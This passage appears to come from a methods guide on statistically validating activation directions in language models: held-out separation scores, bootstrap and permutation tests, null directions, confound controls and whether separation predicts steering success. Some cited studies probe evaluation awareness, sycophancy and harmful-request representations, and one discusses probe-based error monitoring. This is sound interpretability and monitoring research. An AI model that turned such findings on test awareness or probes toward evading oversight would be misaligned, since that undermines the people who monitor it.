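Many papers publish a layer scan without separating the choice of layer from the measurement. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied when models decline to answer. They compared queries that share a template, such as a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about a novel that does not exist. For each of three reasons to decline, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 64 pairs at nearly every one of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers.

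They also measured a Fisher ratio at each layer. The ratio peaked at 1.15 at layer 23 for questions about fictional things, and at 2.65 at layer 21 for harmful requests. It did not rise noticeably in the middle layers for ambiguous questions.

These peaks are values of a ratio, not of d. If the ratio is the squared gap along a line divided by the sum of the two variances, the peaks correspond to a d′ of about 1.5 and 2.3. Measured in-sample on 64 independent examples per group, that ratio has a chance value of r/64, where r is the effective dimension, or about 0.8 when r is 50. The chance value would be lower if the examples came in correlated pairs. If Itai and colleagues instead used the trace ratio, the chance value would be at most 0.016, and both peaks would be far above it.

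Itai and colleagues define the ratio only in words and don't say whether they computed it on the 64 fitting pairs or the 128 test pairs. The ratio's profile across layers is useful for finding layers to examine, but the height of a peak can't be taken as a held-out score. A smooth rise over several layers could still be due to chance, because most of each layer's activations carry over to the next, including accidental differences between the groups.

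### The standard error of d

Even with a perfect split, another test set would give a different score. For two independent, normally distributed groups with equal variances, the standard error of d is approximately

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀) / (n₁n₀) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₀))],

where n₁ and n₀ now count only test examples. The first term comes from the error in the gap. Measured in standard deviations, each group mean has a variance of 1 divided by its group size, and the two variances add up. The second term comes from the error in the pooled standard deviation. An estimate that is 5% too low makes d about 5% too high, so this error matters more when d is large.

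For equal groups of n, the formula becomes

SE = √[(2 + d²/4) / n].

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of d. For a d of 3, a margin of 0.5 therefore requires

n = (2 + 9/4) × (1.96 / 0.5)², or about 65 test examples per group.

| Held-out d | Test examples per group for ±0.5 | For ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 216 |
| 2 | 46 | 288 |
| 3 | 65 | 408 |
| 4 | 92 | 576 |

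Very small test sets give imprecise estimates of d. In the worked example with five projections per group, d was 4.1 with a standard error of 1.1. *Beyond Fixed Directions* had this problem when strict matching of prompt lengths left only 20 examples. Even if all 20 could be used for testing, a d of 3 would have a margin of error of 1.3.

Small samples also make d slightly too large on average. Hedges' correction multiplies it by approximately

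1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₀) − 9].

The correction factor is 0.90 for the ten projections, which reduces 4.1 to 3.7, and 0.994 for 65 examples per group. In cross-fitting, the correction applies to each fold's score before averaging, because averaging the five scores does not remove a bias they share.

Hedges' correction does not correct for the inflation from fitting a direction. In the previous section, 50 meaningless examples per group gave an in-sample score of 12.8, which the correction would lower only to 12.7.

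Heavy tails make the standard error larger than the formula gives, because a few extreme projections can change the pooled standard deviation considerably. If each group followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, measuring a d of 3 with a margin of 0.5 would take about 117 test examples per group.

Matched pairs change both terms. With n pairs and a correlation of ρ between partners,

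SE = √[2(1 − ρ)/n + d²(1 + ρ²)/(4n)].

Pairing reduces the error in the estimated gap but increases the error in the estimated standard deviation, because a pair on an unusual topic affects both groups. With a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the standard error of d falls by about 60% when d is 0.5. When d is 3, the two changes almost cancel, and the study still needs about 65 pairs.

### The bootstrap

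The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in d without assuming normal distributions. The researcher resamples each group's test projections with replacement, keeping the group the same size, and computes d from the resampled data. After 2,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting values form a 95% interval.

Related examples must stay together during resampling too. If a test set contains 13 questions with five paraphrases each, the researcher should draw whole questions, because drawing the 65 paraphrases separately would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Yen resampled by the person each biography described. This barely changed the AUROC interval (0.866–0.939 instead of 0.863–0.940), because 67 positive examples came from 63 people.

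Resampling only the test projections measures the uncertainty for one fixed direction. To include the uncertainty in the direction, the researcher also resamples the fitting part and recomputes the direction each time. The split has to come before the resampling, because a bootstrap sample of the whole dataset contains about a quarter of the original examples more than once, and splitting it afterward would put copies of some examples in both parts.

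### How much data fixes the direction

Sixty-five examples per group may be enough to score a direction but too few to estimate it. To study estimation, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations for each of the 36 datasets in his thesis. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15 with 25 trials per size, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun used 250 pairs for his steering vectors.

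The test is somewhat generous because every subset came from the 500 pairs behind the reference, so the two vectors share some of their chance errors. Let k/n be the squared length of the chance part for n pairs, relative to the squared length of the true difference. The expected cosines are then approximately

with the reference: √[(1 + k/500) / (1 + k/n)]

with the true direction: 1 / √(1 + k/n).

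If the labels were meaningless, k would be infinite, and the direction computed from 100 pairs would still have a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, with the 500-pair reference. If that cosine is 0.9, k is about 31, and the 100-pair direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the true direction.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much Braun's in-sample separation scores are inflated. In-sample d is 1 + k/n times held-out d. With 250 training pairs, that makes it about 12% higher for a dataset that just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs. The faster a dataset converged, the smaller the inflation.

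Split-half cosines avoid the shared errors. The researcher divides the fitting examples into two halves, again keeping related examples together, and computes a direction from each. If the labels are meaningless, the cosine between the two directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√r. If the cosine between the halves is c, the direction from all the fitting examples has an estimated cosine with the true one of

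√[2c / (1 + c)].

Psychologists use the square of this expression, the Spearman-Brown formula, to estimate the reliability of a full test from the correlation between its halves. A split-half cosine as low as 0.6 still implies a cosine of 0.87 for the full sample, about the same as in Braun's borderline case. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

The best way to divide a limited dataset between fitting and testing depends on the effective dimension, r. Suppose the true separation is 3 and the variance along the true direction is typical. If r is 50, increasing the fitting set from 100 to 400 examples per group raises held-out d only from 2.8 to 3.0, so the extra examples are more useful for testing. If r is 500, the same increase raises held-out d from 2.1 to 2.7.

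### A worked case with 500 prompts per group

In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart harmful requests and ordinary instructions lie in chat models' activations. They collected 500 prompts of each kind, matched by number of tokens, and recorded the activation at the last token. They computed a direction from half the prompts and measured d on the other half.

With 250 test prompts per group, the formula gives a standard error of 0.136 for Llama's d of 3.23. The resulting 95% interval, 2.96–3.50, is almost identical to the published interval. The table shows the same calculation for the other three main models, along with their probe accuracies and Φ(d/2), the accuracy of a threshold halfway between the group means when both groups are normal with equal spread.

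| Model | Held-out d | Published interval | Interval from formula | Φ(d/2) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23 | 2.96–3.51 | 2.96–3.50 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.97 | 2.68–3.24 | 2.72–3.22 | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.71 | 2.50–2.95 | 2.47–2.95 | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 2.56–3.12 | 2.63–3.13 | 92.5% | 92.6% |

The published intervals come from a bootstrap that recomputed the direction for each resample. They closely match the formula's intervals, which treat the direction as fixed, and this suggests that uncertainty in the direction added little to their width. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues used only 50 resamples, so just one or two scores lie beyond each end of an interval.

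Three of the probe accuracies are within about a percentage point of Φ(d/2), and Qwen's is almost three points above it. The probes were logistic regressions with five-fold cross-validation. A logistic regression fits its own direction, so it can be more accurate than a threshold along the direction used to compute d.

Across fourteen models, d was on average only 0.07 higher on the fitting half than on the test half. The way Lee and colleagues found their directions helps to explain this. They used contrastive principal component analysis, which compares a chat model with the base model from which it was trained. It looks for the direction v that maximises

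vᵀ(C_chat − αC_base)v,

where C_chat and C_base are the covariance matrices of the two models' activations on the same mixture of prompts. The number α controls how heavily the method penalises variation already present in the base model.

This calculation does not use the labels, so a chance difference between the group means has little influence on the direction, whereas a difference-in-means direction points exactly along that difference. Lee and colleagues used the labels only to choose α from eight values, based on a probe's accuracy on a held-out 20% of the prompts.

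A low effective dimension could also explain part of the result. With 250 fitting examples per group and a true separation of 3, a difference in means would have a train-test gap of about 0.13 if the effective dimension r were 50, and about 1.1 if r were 500. So the measured gap of 0.07 does not show that an in-sample score would be safe to use for a difference in means on the same prompts.

The confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts within the five source datasets, but not for other choices such as the layer and the prompt format. Lee and colleagues do not say which layer produced the four held-out scores, so readers cannot tell how they chose it. Prompt format can also change d far more than sampling error does. Llama's highest d at any layer was 2.44 when Lee and colleagues gave it the prompts as plain text, and 7.32 when they used the model's own chat formatting.

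## Controls that show what the direction is separating

A high held-out d means that the direction separates two sets of examples, but the sets may differ in more than the concept being studied. Researchers often take positive examples from one dataset and negative examples from another, so the sets may also differ in confounds such as length, topic, source or format. A direction that separates the sets by a confound can still have a high d on held-out data, and collecting more data from the same sources won't lower it.

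### A direction that measures length

Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that represents harmful requests. The harmful requests average 40 tokens and the harmless ones 20, with a standard deviation of 8 tokens in each group. The projection onto the direction the researcher finds rises by 0.1 for every token in the prompt, whether or not the request is harmful, and variation unrelated to length or harm adds a standard deviation of 0.6.

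The projection gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The variance within each group is (0.1 × 8)² + 0.6² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. So d is 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 if both groups are normally distributed.

Matching the groups on length shows that the direction was separating prompts by length. The researcher pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same number of tokens, and discards the rest. Both groups then average 30 tokens, and the gap and d fall to zero. The two length distributions overlap by only 21%, so 500 prompts per group yield about 105 pairs. With 105 pairs, d has a standard error of about 0.14, which is small enough to tell 0 from 2.

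Matching works only if the researcher already suspects length. Many studies rely on more general controls, but the length direction would pass several of them.

### Random directions

The weakest control replaces the direction with a random one. Researchers draw each coordinate from a normal distribution, scale the vector to length 1, and project the same examples onto it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used this control on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The control's AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models over ten random seeds. The real direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each model. An AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a d of just over 0.7.

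The useful evidence is that the AUROCs for individual seeds stayed close to 0.5. Their average would be 0.5 for any dataset, even one in which every direction separates the groups, because a random draw is as likely to produce −v as v. If v has an AUROC of 0.9, −v has an AUROC of 0.1.

We can calculate how far they should stray. Along a random direction in p dimensions, the gap has a typical size of ‖δ‖/√p, where δ is the difference between the group means, and the variance is about tr C / p. The typical size of d is therefore

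‖δ‖ / √(tr C),

provided the effective dimension is high. This is Henry's S(l), so a researcher can estimate the result of the control without drawing any directions. If the activations in the length example have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, a random direction has a typical d of 2/64, or 0.03. The length direction, with a d of 2, passes easily.

The random directions in the evaluation-awareness study could not have exposed this kind of confound either. The paper acknowledges that its MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argues that these differences are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs of prompts that produced it matched on all three. However, the test groups still differ, so even a slight tilt towards a style direction could matter. If the two groups were ten standard deviations apart along the style direction, and activations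 within each group varied equally in all directions, a direction with a cosine of only 0.2 to the style direction would have a d of 2 from style alone.

Random directions can rule out a difference so widespread that almost any direction picks it up. Such a difference could arise if a researcher accidentally recorded the two groups at different layers. Random directions can also show that a weak result is unremarkable. The same study correlated each prompt's projection with a rating of how clearly the model said it was being tested. The strongest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them the best random direction correlated more strongly.

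### Shuffled labels

A permutation test compares the real score with the scores that the same procedure produces when the labels are meaningless. It works as follows:

1. Run the whole procedure with the real labels, including any choice of layer, and record d.
2. Shuffle the labels, keeping the group sizes the same. For matched pairs, swap the two labels within each pair at random. Give paraphrases of one prompt the same shuffled label.
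3. Split the data, compute the direction, choose the layer and score the test examples again, using the shuffled labels throughout.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and let b be the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. The whole procedure, including finding the direction, must be rerun for each shuffle because an in-sample score is high even for meaningless labels. If a researcher kept the original direction and shuffled only the labels used for scoring, almost any in-sample score would appear significant.

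Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran this test on Llama-3.3-70B with 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values developers commonly train into models, such as requests to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 58 of them and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali trained logistic regressions to predict which it would do from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

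Jalal-Kamali used nested cross-validation to keep the choice of penalty separate from the measurement of accuracy, and repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.87. From layer 16 onward, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

Those p-values apply to each layer separately. To test the best layer, a researcher would apply each shuffle to all layers and keep the highest score. This test would probably not change the conclusion. With 100 requests and no signal, balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so a peak of 0.87 is far above what the best of 20 layers would reach by chance.

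A confound passes the permutation test because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the confound. In the length example, with 500 test prompts per group, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. The real score of 2 would exceed all 999 shuffled scores, giving a p-value of 0.001.

The researcher can make the test stricter by shuffling labels only among prompts of the same length. The shuffled groups then keep their average lengths of 40 and 20 tokens, so their projection gap stays at about 2, close to the real score. Like matching, this requires a list of suspected confounds.

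### Null directions that resemble the original

A random direction is an easy opponent because it points mostly into parts of the space where activations hardly vary. A covariance-matched direction favours the parts where they vary most. To produce one, draw a vector z of independent normal numbers and calculate

v = C^(1/2)z / ‖C^(1/2)z‖.

The chance difference between two group means has covariance 2C/n, so v has the same distribution as a difference-in-means direction computed from meaningless labels and normal data. C must be the within-group covariance, because the covariance of all the examples together includes the real difference between the means and would tilt the null directions towards that difference.

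Sign randomisation works with matched pairs. For each pair i, the difference dᵢ is the positive member's activation minus the negative member's. Averaging these differences gives the usual difference-in-means direction. Multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging gives a sign-randomised direction, which is equivalent to swapping the labels in about half the pairs.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared several kinds of null direction with a real one. The real direction came from 128 pairs of examples meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The paper used random combinations of the eight leading principal components instead of a full covariance match. It compared steering effects rather than separation scores, but the cosines between directions matter for both.

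| Null directions (320 of each) | SD of cosine with the original | Cosine of 0.5 or more | Stronger effect than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 |
| Within eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 |

A quarter of the sign-randomised directions were still substantially aligned with the original. The four that had a stronger effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the original, so they were very similar to the direction for which they were meant to be controls.

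To see why this happens, let u be the original direction. The randomly signed differences partly cancel, so their sum has a typical length of √n times the root mean square (RMS) of ‖dᵢ‖. Its component along u has a typical size of √n times the RMS of dᵢ · u. Scaling to length 1 cancels √n, leaving a typical cosine of about

A = RMS(dᵢ · u) / RMS(‖dᵢ‖).

For this dataset, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs does not reduce A. If every pair had the same difference, A would be 1, and every sign-randomised direction would be either the original or its exact opposite. The null directions therefore resemble the original most when the pairs are most consistent. Luo and colleagues simulated the procedure for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and the standard deviation of the cosine was at least 0.44 in all of them.

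For round clouds, a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the original has 90% of its d. Some sign-randomised directions will therefore score high on correctly labelled test examples, even when the original direction represents a real concept. The permutation test avoids this because step 3 also shuffles the test labels, which makes the expected gap zero along any direction.

Luo and colleagues stress that the alignment does not invalidate a sign-randomisation p-value. Its validity depends on whether swapping the two members of a pair would leave their distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. But the alignment does limit what the comparison can distinguish, so they recommend reporting A and the distribution of the cosines alongside the p-value.

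A null direction that matches only the covariance can be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and looked for signs that a model used this cue when it explained its answer. In the strongest case, editing activations along a direction fitted to the cue had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

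### Baselines from the input alone

An input baseline tests whether a simple property of the prompt predicts the labels as well as the direction does, which none of these nulls test. It is a classifier trained on such properties, without any activations. In the length example, the token count has a d of 20/8 = 2.5, so a threshold of 30 tokens classifies 89% of the prompts correctly, compared with 84% for the direction.

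Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a baseline of this kind for their study of conflicts between developer and user instructions. They labeled each prompt by the kind of conflict (JSON against plain text, for example), the style of each instruction, and whether the developer or the user asked for each option. A logistic regression on these labels alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 in predicting which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. The best probe reached 0.97, which is 17 points higher. In the two other models they tested, the margins were 20 and 16 points.

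The difference in means reached a peak accuracy of 0.81, well above the chance level of 0.5 but only one point above the baseline. Shuffled labels gave 0.494–0.498, so the permutation control would not have shown how much the kind of conflict could explain.

Even the 17-point margin may be partly due to properties of the prompt. The baseline adds up a separate contribution from each property, so it cannot represent combinations, such as a style of user instruction that works only for some kinds of conflict. A probe could use such combinations. Comparing two accuracies also doesn't show whether the probe and the baseline get the same prompts right. A more direct test is to compute d separately within each kind of conflict, so that differences between kinds cannot contribute to the gap, and average the results.

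Some properties of a prompt are hard to list. Jalal-Kamali suspected that the requests that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and that any competent model would represent this ambiguity. As a baseline, Jalal-Kamali therefore used an identically configured probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. The baseline probe's balanced accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the probe on the 70B model. If the projections were normal with equal spread, these accuracies would correspond to d values of about 1.2 and 2.2.

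Another model given the same prompts therefore reproduced roughly half of the separation. Jalal-Kamali notes that the rest need not all concern the upcoming response, since the larger model may process the prompts in more detail. A small model that matched the large one in accuracy would have been strong evidence that the probe used only information about the prompt.

Sometimes the label is an obvious property of the input. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained probes to distinguish real images from black ones in nine models that process images and text. Balanced accuracy was at least 0.99 in every model, which is unsurprising because a program that checked the pixels would also succeed. Yet the models invented answers to questions about the black images at rates ranging from 1.1% to 99.4%. Hong and Quan conclude only that the activations register the missing image, not that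 the models use this information when they answer.

### Controlling for the model's output

A confound can also arise inside the model. For example, a direction that seems to detect errors may only track the model's confidence, which a researcher can read from the output without a probe.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much this matters for probes that predict loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token. The analysis controlled for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the length of the activation vector. It converted all values to ranks, used linear regression to remove the parts of the probe's score and the loss that the two controls could predict, and correlated what was left.

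In GPT-2, controlling for confidence, measured as the highest output probability, lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Adding the length of the activation as a second control made no further difference. Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. A third control, the entropy of the output probabilities, lowered the GPT-2 correlation to 0.211, so the highest probability had not captured all the output information reflected in the probe's score.

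The same kind of adjustment works for d. Let d_c be the separation score of the control variable itself, and let ρ be its correlation with the projection within each group. We measure both variables in within-group standard deviations. Raising the control by 1 then raises the expected projection by ρ, so the control accounts for ρd_c of the gap. Holding the control fixed also reduces the standard deviation of the projections to √(1 − ρ²). The adjusted score is therefore

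d_adj = (d − ρd_c) / √(1 − ρ²).

In the length example, d is 2, d_c is 2.5 and ρ is 0.8, so the adjusted score is (2 − 2) / 0.6 = 0. Matching gives the same result, but the adjustment uses all 500 prompts in each group. However, it assumes that the relationship between length and projection is linear and has the same slope in both groups. The slope has to be estimated from variation within the groups, because a regression on the pooled data would attribute part of any real difference between them to length.

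### Transfer to a dataset built another way

A transfer test can reveal confounds that nobody has thought to measure. The researcher keeps the direction fixed and computes d on a second dataset with different sources, topics and formats. If the direction separates the groups only because of a quirk in the first dataset, d should fall to near zero on the second, unless the second shares that quirk.

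The score alone does not show why transfer failed. In these invented results, the threshold stays at 1.5, which is the midpoint for the original dataset. The error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates.

| Test dataset | Positive mean | Negative mean | Gap | SD | d | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7% |
| More varied prompts | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 23% |
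| Confound removed | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Both groups shifted | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 47% |

The second and third datasets have the same d for different reasons. In the second, the prompts are more varied, so the concept still moves the projection by 3 units but other differences between prompts add noise. In the third, removing the confound halves the gap, which suggests that the missing half never came from the concept. The raw gaps can be compared because the model, layer and direction are the same. In the last dataset, d is unchanged, but almost all the negative examples lie above the old threshold. Researchers should therefore report both means and both standard deviations as well as d.

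The sign of the gap can also suggest that a direction is separating something other than the intended groups. In the evaluation-awareness study, averaging the projection over all the tokens of a prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 (a d of about −0.7) in the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B when the test prompts came from MASK. The order was the opposite on two other benchmarks, which contain maths problems and questions about common misconceptions. A direction that represented being tested should place all three benchmarks on the same side of ordinary conversation. The reversal suggests that, when the projection is averaged this way, the direction was responding to some other difference between the datasets.

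Successful transfer is weaker evidence if the datasets share a confound, such as harmful requests being longer than harmless ones in both. A second dataset is most informative when it reverses the suspected confound. If its harmful requests averaged 20 tokens and its harmless ones 40, the length direction would have a d of −2, whereas a direction that represented only harm would still have a positive d.

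### When a control removes real signal

Strict controls can remove part of the concept being measured. Suppose a model detects that a statement is false, and this makes its predictions about what comes next less confident. Confidence then differs between true and false statements because of the concept. With the same numbers as in the length example, controlling for confidence would reduce d from 2 to 0, even though the direction tracked the detection of falsehood.

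The same difficulty applies to the published baselines. The ambiguity that the small Llama model detected may be what leads the large one to ask for clarification. The kind of conflict affects which instruction a model follows, so any accurate internal signal of the outcome will correlate with the kind of conflict. It would therefore be wrong to treat the whole baseline accuracy of 0.72 or 0.80 as an artefact.

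The right control depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that activations contain information about errors does not need to control for confidence. Carmichael wanted to find errors that monitoring the output would miss, so the control had to remove information already available from the output. The arithmetic is the same whether a variable is a nuisance or a consequence of the concept, so the researcher has to argue for one or the other, and should publish the scores before and after adjustment.

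Under Eftekharizadeh's proposed asymmetric rule, a positive claim must pass its control, but a failure shows only that the claim is "not established". By this rule, an adjusted d of zero would be a reason to withdraw the claim that the direction represents harm, but it would not show that the model has no representation of harm.

Balanced data can resolve some of these cases. A researcher could collect equal numbers of short harmful, long harmful, short harmless and long harmless requests, so that length no longer differs between the groups. Suppose that harm itself adds 1 to the projection in the length example. The original data would have a gap of 3 and a d of 3, while the balanced data would have a gap of 1. This smaller gap is the contribution of harm alone, found without a regression.

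## Whether separation predicts the effect of steering

A balanced dataset can show that a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones because of harm and not length. It can't show that the model does anything with the direction. A separation score describes activations, while the effect of steering depends on how later layers respond when the activations change. Claims about directions therefore involve three different properties:

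| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | An observer can read the concept from the activations | Measure d or AUROC on held-out examples |
| Steerable | Adding the direction changes the output as intended | Add a multiple of v and compare outputs |
| Used | The model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes | Remove the component along v and compare outputs |

If the separation along a direction predicted the effect of steering with it, researchers could avoid a lot of work. Computing d from stored activations takes seconds, whereas a steering test requires running the model again for every direction, layer and strength.

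### Why separation should help

Contrastive activation addition, the steering method that Braun studied, adds λ(μ₁ − μ₀) to an activation, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the negative group's mean moves exactly onto the positive group's mean. If both groups are normal with equal spread, the share of negative examples above the midpoint between the original means rises from 1 − Φ(d/2) to Φ(d/2). That share rises from 7% to 93% when d is 3, but only from 40% to 60% when d is 0.5. Braun concludes that a constant shift should work well for separated groups and poorly for overlapping ones.

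The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to the training activations. Braun recorded those while the model processed an answer already in the prompt, then steered the model on prompts it had not yet answered. He notes that producing an answer and continuing after one probably require different internal representations. Activations on the unanswered prompts may not lie where the negative group's do, so the share that crosses the midpoint could be quite different.

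Crossing the midpoint also matters only if later layers respond to an activation's position along the direction. Let m(h) be the model's preference for the target answer when the activation is h, and let g(h) be the slope of m along v, meaning the rise in preference per unit moved. If G is the projection gap, a small steering strength λ changes the preference by about

λ × G × g(h).

The separation score is G/s, where s is the pooled standard deviation, and it contains no information about the slope g. Steering raises every projection by the same amount, λG, whether or not the groups overlap. If steering lowers the preference for some prompts, either g is negative there or the push is too large for the approximation to hold. Overlap between the projections cannot by itself explain the drop.

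### Thirty-six behaviours in one model

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether separation predicts the effect of steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 datasets, each containing two-choice questions about one behaviour, such as seeking wealth or agreeing with a political view. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector at layer 13 from 250 training prompts and tested it on 500 others. Braun's thesis describes the same experiments in more detail, so it is not independent evidence.

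Braun and colleagues measured preference as the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, so raising the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer against the other by e, or about 2.7. To measure steerability, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged the preference over the test prompts at each strength, and took the slope of the line that best fit those averages.

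Steering increased the preference for the target answer on average, but decreased it for about a third of all test prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the log-odds of the target answer by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 (multiplying the odds by roughly 8 to 23), depending on the format of the training prompts. In the six least steerable, the average effect was negative with some formats.

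Steering worked better on datasets with a higher d′. Braun found that d′ had a statistically significant rank correlation with each of the steerability ranking, the average effect and the share of prompts pushed the wrong way. With only 36 datasets, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't establish a close relationship.

d′ and the size of the steering effect are linked partly because both increase with the projection gap G. Steerability is approximately G times the average slope g, and d′ is G divided by the spread. If one dataset has a gap of 6 and another has a gap of 2, with the same spread and slopes, both d′ and steerability are three times as high for the first. This difference arises because the first dataset's vector is three times as long, even though the model is equally sensitive to both directions.

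The steering vectors in Braun's data varied in length. The difference between the two activations in a pair was typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The paired differences had similar lengths across datasets, so the best steering vectors were at least about twice as long as the worst. Scaling all vectors to the same length before steering would remove length as a shared factor.

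The share of prompts pushed the wrong way is better evidence, because for a small push it depends only on the sign of g(h). A longer vector pushes those prompts further the wrong way without changing how many there are. The correlation between d′ and this share therefore suggests that later layers respond more consistently to well-separated directions.

### What the reuse of training data changes

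Braun computed d′ on the same prompts he used to find the directions, which inflates the values. He measured steering on other prompts, so those results are not inflated, but they apply only to new questions from the same datasets in the same format.

Reusing the data inflates the scores more for datasets whose vectors settle more slowly as pairs are added, and in Braun's tests those tended to be the less steerable datasets. It therefore raises the lowest scores most and narrows the differences between datasets. Because the inflation isn't uniform, it can change the rank correlations.

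Chance differences between the group means also raise in-sample d′ while tilting the vector away from the true difference, which should weaken steering. Both effects would weaken a positive correlation, so reusing the data probably didn't create the one Braun found. But it makes his d′ values unsuitable as cutoffs, so a researcher who wants a rule such as "steer only if d′ exceeds 2" would have to set the cutoff using held-out scores.

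Reusing the training activations is a bigger problem for Braun's check with linear discriminant analysis, which could have separated them almost perfectly whatever the labels. The resulting d′ scores would then be poor predictors of steering even if separation and steerability were strongly linked. The d′ along the discriminant direction did not correlate significantly with the d′ along the difference in means, and in the third quarter of the steerability ranking it did not fall significantly as steerability fell. These results might mean that only separation along the steering vector itself matters, or they might be due to the reuse.

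### Raising agreement without improving steering

Braun and colleagues found that directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual paired differences, also predicted steering success. If the paired differences all have about the same length, this average is roughly the length of the steering vector divided by that length. The ratios above therefore correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

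If agreement among the paired differences caused good steering, raising it for a given behaviour should improve steering. Braun and colleagues ran something close to this test by comparing seven training prompt formats, which combined a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples in different ways. In the formats with instructions but no filled-in answer, the paired differences agreed far more closely. Braun and colleagues report that vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 for most datasets.

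Steering did not improve, and no format clearly outperformed the others. With each format, steering still pushed 29–43% of the test prompts the wrong way. Vectors trained on different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet a dataset that was hard to steer with one format was usually hard to steer with the rest. All the test prompts followed the standard format, which might favour vectors trained on it. Even so, the results are evidence against treating agreement as the cause of good steering.

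The answer tokens may explain part of the result. In a dataset of yes/no questions, the target answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, write each paired difference as

±t + b,

where t comes from the answer token and b from the behaviour. The sign depends on which answer matches the behaviour. When the two answers are equally common, t cancels in the average, so the steering vector doesn't contain it, but every paired difference still does.

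Suppose the behaviour term b is the same for every pair, and the token term t is perpendicular to b and √3 times as long. Each paired difference then has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5 with the steering vector, even though the behaviour moves every activation in the same way. Formats without a filled-in answer have no token term, so their agreement can be higher even if the model represents the behaviour no more clearly. The question format can therefore lower agreement without changing d along b, because t adds nothing to projections onto b.

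### Six models and 38 datasets

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 26 datasets on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They computed the steering vector and the separation measures from half of each dataset, and the steerability score from the other half. They used the trace ratio, which counts the spread in every coordinate, instead of d. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

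| Measure | Correlation with steerability, by model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
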